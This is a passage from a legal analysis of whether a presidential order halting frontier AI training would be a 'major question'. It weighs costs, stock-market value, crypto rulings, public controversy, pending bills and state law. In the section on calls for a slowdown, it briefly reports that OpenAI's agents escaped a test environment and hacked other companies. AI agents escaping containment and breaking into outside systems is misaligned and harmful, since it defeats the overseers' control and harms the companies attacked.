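Only the high case for the general halt exceeds the nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case, and it is less than a quarter of the $430 billion in *Nebraska*. If spending stayed level, the cost of the general halt would take almost five years to reach $430 billion. Developers could cancel or rent out capacity long before then, which would slow the increase, but growth in their budgets would speed it up. The threshold halt stays well below $50 billion even in its high case, which still amounts to billions of dollars, as the compliance costs in *West Virginia* did.

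The cost depends heavily on how much capacity developers could switch to other uses. If they switched 80% of it in the general halt's high case, the cost would fall from about $100 billion to under $40 billion. There are good reasons to expect a high figure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), citing *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), reported that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) had already described a shortage in April. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power, according to a report on its share-offering documents (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic acknowledged in the documents that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long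 contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Those conditions might not last through a halt. If five developers released their training chips at once, the price of short-term capacity would probably fall. Better models also attract much of the new demand, so a freeze on new models could slow demand growth. Meanwhile, newer chips are easing the shortage. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

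A court could also reach a lower estimate by counting only the value that idle computing equipment loses. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus with 1 gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so the equipment would lose about $4.6 billion of its value each year. OpenAI's 2025 budget was roughly $14 billion a year per gigawatt because it also had to cover electricity, buildings, financing and the cloud companies' profits. Counting only the equipment's lost value would cut the estimates by about two-thirds, and the general halt would then cost less than $50 billion even in the high case.

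### Whether the industry's size makes any halt major

Challengers could argue that these cost calculations don't matter. In *Brown & Williamson*, the Court cited the tobacco industry's size without calculating the cost of complying with the agency's rules. Under Gorsuch's list, control over a significant portion of the economy is also enough, even without billions in compliance costs. With data-center investment at 2.5% of GDP, any order that stops the industry's leading companies from developing their main product would seem to qualify.

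The government would answer that a halt would leave most of that investment lawful, including the data centers and chips that serve existing models. Those models already earn a lot of money. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The government has the stronger argument if the challengers rely only on the size of the industry's investment. If size were enough, even a duty to report training runs would be a major question, contrary to Kavanaugh's distinction between heavy and light regulation. A court has to ask what the government would control, which cannot be determined from total investment.

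But the government's reply is incomplete, because the EPA's rule in *West Virginia* also left most of the power industry's business lawful, and the majority still objected to the agency's deciding how the country should generate its power. Challengers could similarly describe the general halt as a decision about whether the AI industry may develop further, and the sums invested would help show why that decision matters. Unless the government's reading of the statute would also permit a general halt, this argument is harder to make against the threshold halt, because developers could continue to train at today's scale.

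### Investment in the next generation of models

Challengers can also argue that investors built today's data centers for models that do not exist yet. On this view, most of the harm would fall outside the direct cost of a halt, because the spending would remain lawful but the reason for it would be undermined.

The developers' own plans partly support this. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company's ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" frontier models depends on growing amounts of computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as using AI to develop better AI, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to competitors if this fails. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, which Rijo says extend over two decades. Alphabet reported future purchase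 commitments of $924 billion. Companies that commit this much presumably expect to earn more than today's models can bring in.

The same facts also help the government. Anthropic's statement covers deploying models as well as training them, and data centers can do both. Anthropic's software already moves its work among several types of chip from different suppliers. The commitments cover many years of spending, so comparing them directly with the annual cost of a halt would exaggerate the harm.

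A better measure is how much investment companies would cancel. A 7% cut to the four companies' planned 2026 spending would remove $50 billion, and a cut of nearly 60% would remove $430 billion. The general halt could plausibly cause the smaller cut, because companies would hesitate to build for training runs that might never become legal. The larger cut is hard to imagine while demand for existing models exceeds supply.

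Canceling investment costs the economy less than the amount canceled, because companies keep the money and much of it would have gone to foreign suppliers. Furman estimates that losing the entire boom would reduce US output by about $100 billion a year, not counting the effect of lower stock prices. A halt that canceled half of it would therefore reduce output by roughly $50 billion a year.

The argument is much weaker for a brief halt. Alphabet's servers have useful lives of about six years and its data centers seven to 40, so a 90-day delay would take up little of the time in which they can earn a return. Investors might still cut spending if they expected the government to renew the order. In the single-company halt, competitors could release better models while the developer waits, and some customers can leave at any time, as Anthropic's can. Losing business could cost the developer much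 more than its idle chips, but competitors would gain much of that business, so the loss to the economy would be smaller than the developer's.

Challengers would need evidence that investors had planned for larger training runs and would withdraw without them. Companies' internal forecasts, the terms of data-center leases and the reaction of stock prices to news of a halt could help show this.

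## The share of stock-market value tied to AI firms

In October 2026, companies linked to AI made up almost half the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 of the largest US companies. Opponents could cite this figure as evidence that a halt raises a major question. It is less clear that judges should give the figure weight, because share prices reflect investors' expectations, and none of the Supreme Court's leading major-questions cases relied on them.

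### Which companies count as AI companies

In the latest count, the market analyst Jim Bianco put 41 AI-related companies at 48.68% of the S&P 500 (*The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, 2026). His list, which he took from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment.

Other analysts define AI firms differently. *The $42 Trillion AI Economy* (Hoffman, 2026), written for the website BestBrokers, counted 218 companies, including industrial suppliers and sellers of business software, and found that they made up 62% of the index. The 28 suppliers of AI chips and hardware in Hoffman's analysis made up only 18%, according to Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis*. *AI Trade Risk* (Suresh, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs put the share at nearly 45% in April, up from about 25% in 2022.

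| Who counted | Date of count | Companies included | Share of S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestBrokers, narrow | July 2026 | 28 suppliers of AI chips and hardware | 18% |
| Goldman Sachs | April 2026 | AI-linked stocks | Nearly 45% |
| Bianco | October 2026 | 41 AI-related companies | 49% |
| BestBrokers, broad | July 2026 | 218 companies with a link to AI | 62% |

None of these definitions matches the companies that a halt would bind. Of the five leading developers, Alphabet and Meta are long-standing members of the index. *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Bloomberg analysis, reports that these two, Amazon and Tesla together make up about 15% of the index, so Alphabet and Meta alone make up less. Nvidia accounts for about 8%. It would lose chip orders, but it would have to stop training of its own only if it had a large run planned.

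None of the counts include OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had listed its shares by early November. Anthropic has filed to list, and investors told its banks that a reasonable valuation might be $1.4–1.5 trillion. OpenAI has filed confidentially and could list in 2027 at the earliest. SpaceX, which has an AI business as well as its rockets and satellites, listed in 2026 at $1.8 trillion.

### Why market value might matter

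*Brown & Williamson* gives challengers their best legal argument, because the Court considered the tobacco industry's size, and market value is one measure of size. The 1897 railroad opinion also helps them. Railroads peaked at about 63% of the US stock market in the late 1800s, according to a Bank of America comparison in Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026). Bianco found that AI's share now exceeds every other peak in that comparison, including the 41% that technology, media and telecom stocks reached in the late 1990s.

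A fall in AI shares would also hurt people who never chose to invest in AI. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 pension funds and found that about 44% of their stock holdings, or $610 billion, was in the technology sector. A court applying Kavanaugh's factors could count the members of those funds among the people affected.

Rising share prices also affect the wider economy through household spending, because people tend to spend more when their investments gain value. Furman estimates that data-center investment and the stock boom have together raised GDP by about 0.6%, twice the effect of the investment alone, and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. Edwards (2026) reports in *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* that the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics credited AI investment and gains in tech shares with a third of US growth.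 With growth at 2.2%, that is about 0.7 percentage points in a year.

A loss of half a million jobs would far exceed the tens of thousands that the EPA expected its power-plant rule to eliminate. But Furman's figure is for the whole boom. A halt would cause a loss of that size only if it eliminated both the investment and the stock gains, and most of the investment would remain lawful.

### Why courts might disregard it

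A share price reflects expectations about many years of profits, and it can fall without any change in what a company has to spend. The quantities in the Supreme Court's cases, such as compliance costs, canceled debt and the number of people covered, are more closely tied to what the government was trying to do. Even *Brown & Williamson* discussed tobacco's place in the economy without mentioning share prices, quoting Congress's description of tobacco as "one of the greatest basic industries of the United States".

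Using market value as the test would also make too many questions major. At the index's July value, Bianco's 41 companies were worth about $33 trillion. If their shares fell by 1.3%, investors would lose $430 billion, as much as the student debt at issue in *Nebraska*. Falls of that size happen on ordinary trading days, and an antitrust suit or a new safety rule could easily cause one.

The distortion is worse for the single-company halt. If investors valued Anthropic at $1.45 trillion, a 3.5% fall would match the nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case, even though the direct cost of a 30-day review might be only $35 million.

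A court also cannot simply add market losses to the costs of idle chips and abandoned work. A company's share price falls partly because investors expect it to bear those costs, so the sum would count them twice.

The government has the better argument on this point. The effect of share prices on household spending is a real economic consequence, and a court could reasonably consider a careful estimate of it. But the trillions of dollars of market value mainly show that AI is a large industry, which data-center spending already shows.

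### The crypto-asset rulings

Cryptocurrency companies have already argued that their industry's size makes regulating it a major question. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on stocks and other investments, was suing several of them for selling or trading unregistered securities. Blockworks' *Crypto Industry Bets on New Supreme Court Doctrine to Push SEC Out* (2023) reports that Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, argued that the SEC was claiming authority over a "significant portion of the American economy". Crypto-assets were worth roughly $1 trillion in mid-2023 and more than $2 trillion by March 2024.

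The first court to consider the argument rejected it in July 2023. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Terraform Labs Pte. Ltd*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2023) refused to dismiss a suit against a crypto company whose coins had collapsed the year before, wiping out over $40 billion of market value. He held that an industry has vast economic and political significance only if it resembles industries the Supreme Court has already recognized, and that crypto fell "far short" of energy and tobacco. He reasoned that if crypto qualified, almost every large industry would too, and agencies could not do their jobs.

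Rakoff also reasoned that requiring truthful marketing of some crypto-assets did not transform the SEC's role, which was to make sure that investors received adequate disclosure. Congress had given the agency power over "investment contracts", a deliberately general term, so that it could deal with new kinds of investment.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla followed him in March 2024 in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc.* She found the crypto industry less significant than the energy market in *West Virginia* or the student debt in *Nebraska*. She thought it perhaps more important that the SEC was using its existing enforcement power, since a ruling for the agency would only require some sales to comply with longstanding law. Coinbase had also pointed to crypto bills in Congress, but Failla replied that courts must apply existing law until Congress changes it.

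Neither judge put a dollar value on the crypto market when discussing the major questions doctrine. If a dollar of market value counted as much as a dollar of student debt, crypto would have been several times more significant than the debt to which Failla compared it. Her conclusion makes sense only if the two amounts measure different things.

Crypto companies kept raising the argument after Rakoff's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Companies Push High Court Doctrine Despite Terra Setback* (2023). Judges in Washington and San Francisco rejected it in 2024 in the SEC's suits against the exchanges Binance and Kraken. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, before an appeals court could review Failla's decision. All of these rulings came from trial courts, so other courts do not have to follow them.

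The table compares the crypto suits with the general halt. The figure for crypto ownership comes from the law journal article *Cryptic Conundrum*.

| Factor | SEC's crypto suits | General halt |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Roughly $1 trillion to over $2 trillion of crypto-assets | About $33 trillion of shares in 41 companies |
| People exposed | 27% of US adults reportedly owned crypto in 2024 | Members of pension funds and other shareholders; users waiting for new models |
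| What companies must do | Register and tell investors the truth | Stop every training run above 10^26 operations |
| Fit with the statute | A general term meant to cover new investments | No provision on AI training |
| Past practice | Decades of suits over new kinds of investment | A reporting duty from 2023 to 2025, with no power to stop a run |

AI companies could get past Rakoff's first objection more easily than Terraform could, because the scale of data-center investment makes the comparison with the energy industry reasonable. But the market values in the table are less comparable than they look, because the SEC was regulating the crypto-assets themselves, while a halt would regulate training and affect shareholders only indirectly.

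The difference in what companies must do probably matters more. A duty to report large training runs would resemble the disclosure the SEC was enforcing, and the crypto rulings would help the government defend it. The general halt is closer to the tobacco rule in *Brown & Williamson*, which Rakoff described as leading to a complete prohibition of tobacco products. For the single-company halt, officials could copy the SEC and call their order the routine enforcement of an old law against a new technology, but they would still have to connect the old law to training.

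### What price falls can show about a halt

Investors recently reacted to the prospect of government limits on AI, although the limits concerned data-center construction. In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, voters approved most of 41 ballot measures to slow data-center projects. Two days later the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). By that afternoon, US stocks had lost roughly $3 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*), about seven times the debt at issue in *Nebraska*. Nvidia was down almost 9%, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron were down about 15% each.

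This is a weak preview of a training halt, though challengers might present it as one. A ban on new data centers limits the capacity to serve existing models and directly reduces chip orders, whereas a training halt would leave companies free to keep building. Other news may also have affected the market. Besides the election, Gioino mentions disappointing technology earnings, a rebound in oil prices and an overnight sell-off in Asia. The S&P 500 had risen 1.6% on November 4, when investors already knew the election results.

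Individual companies' gains and losses on November 4 are more informative than the total. Vistra, a power producer, fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centers, fell 13%. But shares in some of the largest technology companies, which pay for the data centers, rose. A halt could likewise hurt suppliers while saving some developers the large sums they spend to keep up with competitors, at least if those competitors had to stop too.

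In January 2025, without any government order, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable model that it had trained cheaply. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, but they later changed their minds, and Nvidia's value has since passed $5 trillion. A judge who had relied on that one-day loss would have badly overestimated the lasting harm.

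The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic was more like a single-company halt, but Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. The share prices of its suppliers and competitors could have moved in opposite directions, since a competitor might gain the customers Anthropic lost.

Calls for a slowdown, like those from several AI executives in September 2026, raise a different difficulty. They can change the chance of a halt without making one certain, so the resulting price movement captures only part of the effect. If nothing else affects prices:

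fall if a halt were certain ≈ observed fall ÷ increase in the probability of a halt

Suppose AI shares fall 1% after a speech. If the speech raised the probability of a halt by five percentage points, investors expect a halt to reduce share prices by about 20%. If it raised the probability by only two points, they expect a 50% reduction. Nobody can observe the probability directly, so two expert witnesses could reach very different estimates from the same price movement.

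The best evidence would be the market's reaction to a surprise halt. An economist could compare AI shares with the rest of the market in the hours after the announcement, before other news affected prices. But investors would be guessing how long the order would last. After a 90-day threshold halt, a large fall might mean that they expected the government to renew the order, and a small fall might mean that they expected a court to strike it down. In the second case, a judge who relied on the price change would be treating investors' forecast of the ruling as evidence for the ruling.

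## Political controversy over AI and over a halt

Political controversy can make a question major, as can the money at stake. Congress, voters and the AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing over how to control AI, so challengers to a halt would have evidence of controversy. It is less clear how much of that argument concerns an order to stop training.

### What courts accept as political evidence

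Oregon allows doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who ask for them. In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that this was not a legitimate medical purpose under federal drug law, so doctors who did it could lose the registration they needed to prescribe controlled drugs. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). It said that assisted suicide had been the subject of an "earnest and profound debate" across the country, and that the issue's importance made such an indirect grant of power "all the more suspect".

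The economic stakes were negligible, since only 37 patients ended their lives with drugs prescribed under Oregon's law in 2004. Political importance can therefore count even when hardly any money is involved. But the case does not establish that heated debate is enough on its own, because the justices had already given other reasons to reject the rule. The main one was that the statute left medical judgments to the health secretary and the regulation of doctors largely to the states.

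Later cases relied more on what Congress had done.

| Case | What people were debating | What Congress had done |
|---|---|---|
| *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) | Assisted suicide | Failed to pass bills in 1998 and 1999 that would have given the attorney general the power |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | A vaccination-or-testing mandate | A majority of the Senate voted to disapprove the mandate |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Emissions trading for power plants | Repeatedly rejected similar programs |
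| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Canceling student debt | Considered more than 80 student-loan bills in one two-year term |

In *Gonzales*, the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned the failed bills only when recounting the history of the dispute. By *West Virginia*, the Court had made Congress's refusal to pass such bills part of its reasoning, and it quoted the sentence about an earnest and profound debate. In *Nebraska*, Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the sharp debate over debt cancellation with the broad agreement behind the statute the government relied on.

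In all four cases, people argued about the measure itself or something very close to it. For AI, much of the available evidence is more general.

### Public opinion and election money

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, while 2% thought progress was too slow. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and a few weeks later it found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held that view. The AP-NORC Center's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a similar result in October.

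Agreement this broad is hard to cite as evidence of a debate, and the government could argue that a halt would simply carry out the public's wishes. But people who want slower progress do not necessarily want the president to order it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Only 11% chose the president, although eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advancement. In another poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Americans seem to agree that someone should keep AI under control but disagree about who, which is close to the question courts consider under the major questions doctrine.

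Polls on a slowdown are more relevant than polls on the speed of progress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a poll published by the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. But a slowdown could mean anything from longer safety tests to the general halt.

AI groups also spent money on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules over state ones, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues predict that spending in the 2028 elections will far exceed what AI groups spent in the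 midterms. A court could take these sums as proof that AI matters politically, but they are little evidence of controversy over a training halt in particular, because the two groups were fighting over AI regulation as a whole.

### Calls for a slowdown and the president's response

Employees of AI companies have come closer to the subject of a halt. On July 28, 2026, they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by August 2, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees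 call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They were requesting the means to slow down if necessary, which is far less than a halt.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

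Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

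Trump's position has moved back and forth. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

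On September 29, between the first two statements, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House has since set a deadline of December 31 for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. Senator Adam Schiff had already argued that voluntary promises would not be enough and that legislation was needed to require independent monitoring of every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

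A president's changes of mind help challengers show that an issue has drawn public attention, though they are not evidence of what authority Congress granted decades ago. In the net neutrality case, then-Judge Kavanaugh treated President Obama's intervention as a sign of such attention. If Trump ordered a halt after opposing robust regulation, the reversal would probably attract even more attention than an order from a president who had always supported a halt.

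### Bills to let the government block models

Lawmakers in both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). By early December, three proposals on frontier AI were attracting the most serious attention: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Challengers would ask why Congress is debating whether to grant this power if the Defense Production Act or IEEPA already provides it.

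Under the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, federal officials could require companies to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", Hashim and colleagues report. Computation is one such input, so this provision could allow something close to a halt on training above a computing threshold. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency halt orders almost immediately after the bill became law. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, called this "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

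Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, resembles the single-company halt. It would authorize the homeland security secretary to order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

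These proposals suggest their sponsors doubt the president's existing powers, but they could have other reasons to legislate. A new law could remove legal uncertainty, limit when officials may intervene, or add penalties and inspections that no current statute provides. Even a lawmaker who believed the Defense Production Act already covered a halt might prefer a statute written for AI.

Congress has not rejected the idea either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on December 3. This is much weaker evidence of congressional opposition than the repeated rejections in *West Virginia*. Unpassed bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.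 Challengers could then count them as failed proposals, though many would have failed only because time ran out.

### How much unpassed bills prove

The Supreme Court has warned against reading much into failed legislation. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), it called such proposals "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute, partly because lawmakers may reject a bill when they think existing law already covers the subject. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Court likewise thought later Congresses' failure to limit greenhouse gases was not evidence of what Congress meant in the 1970s.

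The warning applies to AI. The members who passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and IEEPA in 1977 were not thinking about frontier models, and a stalled bill in 2026 cannot show what they meant by "facilities" or "property". The bills also stalled amid disputes over other matters. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June proposal to override state laws on AI development, which a safety group criticized as too weak. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. A senator could support the power to block models but oppose the draft because of the override.

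Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on why the doctrine exists. Legal Planet's *Whose Major Questions Doctrine?* (2023) stresses that Roberts and Justice Gorsuch justified it differently in *West Virginia*. Roberts appealed to common sense about what Congress likely intended. On that view, bills from 2026 are poor evidence of that intent, because different people wrote them at a different time. Gorsuch based the doctrine on the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress. If the aim is to keep important choices with today's elected lawmakers, the fact that they are working on this one matters much more.

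Failed bills are therefore reasonable evidence that an issue is important but weak evidence of what an older statute means. Gorsuch proposed using them in roughly this way.

Laws that Congress passes are more informative. In *Brown & Williamson*, the Court relied on six tobacco statutes enacted since 1965, which together left little room for the agency's claim. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, a president could base a halt on it instead of stretching an older law. If Congress instead passed a bill that let officials block the release of models but not their training, challengers would argue that it had deliberately withheld power over training.

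### State AI laws

Gorsuch's list also includes intrusion into areas that states traditionally regulate. This factor had a solid basis in *Gonzales*, because states had long licensed doctors and the federal drug law assumed they would keep doing so. It is much weaker for AI training, because state regulation of frontier AI is too recent to amount to much of a tradition. The frontier laws in California and New York date from 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill in 2026, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

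A halt would not displace these laws either. A company could obey a federal order to stop its largest runs and still publish the safety information that California requires. In *Gonzales*, by contrast, the federal rule would have substantially disrupted a practice that Oregon had chosen to permit. Challengers might reply that a state that regulates large training runs without banning them has also chosen to permit them. That argument is too broad, because almost any federal restriction forbids something that some state allows.

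The struggle between Washington and the states over AI law is better evidence of political importance than of intrusion. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program, but the effort has stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Legisletter's *H.R. 8031* reports that a House bill to void the order had 35 cosponsors when Representative Don Beyer introduced it in March.

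Opinion in Congress has since moved toward preserving state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Lawmakers clearly care about who regulates AI, but their dispute has been about whether the federal government may remove state restrictions, and a halt would instead add a federal restriction.

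### Whether general controversy extends to a narrow halt

A government lawyer could accept that AI is controversial and still deny that a particular order is. Much of the political debate in 2026 was about other subjects. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on new data centers was going mainstream among House Democrats in July. Voters also argued over jobs, and lawmakers argued over the release of dangerous models and the fate of state laws. None of the example orders would stop anyone from building a data center or releasing a finished model.

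This reply has some force because the Court's precedents involved more specific disputes. People were arguing about canceling student debt when the government canceled it, and about assisted suicide when the attorney general tried to stop it. If controversy over an entire technology were enough, an order about chatbot labels could become a major question because voters worry about superintelligence.

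The reply is weakest for the general halt. Slowing AI development is now debated in its own right, and even Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block risky training, opposes a general pause. A president who imposed one would be opposing some of the best-known advocates of caution as well as opponents of regulation.

The evidence that a threshold halt would be controversial is mixed. It would last 90 days, close to the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan, but his waiting period concerns the use of one model to build the next, not the size of a training run. Sacks's attack on the plan suggests that even limited delays are contested. The single-company halt has the least direct evidence of controversy. The Kill Switch Act has supporters in both parties, and a one-off review of a dangerous run might cause little public argument unless the company resisted.

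Challengers could answer that the breadth of the power the government claims matters more than the narrowness of the order. In *Gonzales*, the Court observed that the government's reasoning would let the attorney general decide whether any drug could be used for any purpose, not just assisted suicide. If a halt at a single company rested on an equally broad theory, controversy over government control of AI development would again be relevant.

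### Whether opponents can create a major question

If courts treat political controversy as evidence that a question is major, a policy's opponents have a reason to create controversy. Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman (2023) object in *The New Major Questions Doctrine* that political movements can in effect amend a broad statute without passing a law, by stirring up opposition to an agency's policy. An AI company could spend heavily on advertising against a halt and then cite the resulting controversy in court.

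The Court has not guarded against this. Roberts cited the debates that the government's debt plan had set off in *Nebraska*, and Kavanaugh cited the public comments on the net neutrality rule. A judge could reduce the problem by considering only evidence from before the order, and by giving more weight to votes in Congress than to advertisements or comments. For a halt in the near future, the date limit would exclude little, because the polls, the bills and the employees' letter already exist.

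Supporters of a halt can also make it look like a major question. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organizations told Senate leaders that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", hoping to persuade Congress to set binding standards. Challengers could quote the same words against a halt, just as Roberts used the government's own figures against the tariffs. The doctrine therefore restricts the executive most on the issues that worry the public most. Its defenders accept this result because they think Congress should decide those issues.

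### Support from the regulated companies

If the developers themselves want a slowdown, officials might argue that stopping a few runs is less contentious than it looks. OpenAI signed a statement accompanying the employees' letter, and Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company believes that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, and it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government.

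*West Virginia* is strong evidence against this argument. Several large power companies defended the EPA's authority in that case, and the majority still found the question major. The doctrine protects Congress's role, so companies cannot give the president a power that Congress has withheld.

The developers' support is also conditional. OpenAI referred to a future need and to working alongside other developers, and Amodei wants legislation. Neither has endorsed a president acting alone under a statute from 1950 or 1977. Industry support is least likely for a single-company halt, because a company might welcome a halt that bound its competitors equally but fight one that applied only to itself. Suppliers, data-center owners and customers could oppose an order that the developers accepted. The developers' support can also become part of the controversy, as Sacks's charge of regulatory capture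 shows.

Company support for a halt could matter more to whether a court hears a challenge to it. Developers that agree with a halt are unlikely to sue, and another plaintiff would have to show that the order caused it a concrete injury. A cloud company that lost a contract because of the halt might be able to show that, but a citizen who only objected to the president's decision would not.

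## Whether the government has claimed such a power before

No president has ordered an American company to stop a domestic training run. But since 2023 the government has required developers to report large runs, tried to control exports of model weights and, for 18 days in June 2026, restricted access to two finished models. Officials defending a halt would cite these measures as precedents, and challengers would respond that a halt goes much further than these measures did.

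### Why past practice matters

The Supreme Court treats long disuse of a power as a clue that Congress never granted it. If an old statute allowed something so useful, some earlier official would probably have done it. That reasoning counted against both the workplace vaccination mandate and Trump's tariffs. The Court also compares the claimed power with the agency's ordinary work, as it did in *West Virginia*.

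Earlier uses of a statute help the government only if they resemble the new use. In *Nebraska*, the Education Department had used the same law to change student-loan rules, but the Court described those changes as modest and narrow. In *West Virginia*, the government pointed to a 2005 rule that let power plants trade mercury allowances. The majority replied that the EPA had based the mercury limit on equipment plants could install, whereas no equipment would have let a coal plant meet the limit in dispute.

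Courts sometimes uphold a new use of federal power. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld the vaccine mandate for health workers. It accepted that the rule went further than earlier ones, but noted that hospitals already had to follow detailed federal conditions and that the health secretary had never faced an infection problem on that scale. A lawyer defending a training halt could make a similar argument about frontier AI, but would have much less routine regulation to point to.

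### Reporting duties under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their large training runs. The order relied on Title VII of the Act, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Title VII lets the president gather information that is "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act, or for studying whether American industry can support national defense. The Act's main powers to compel companies are in Title I.

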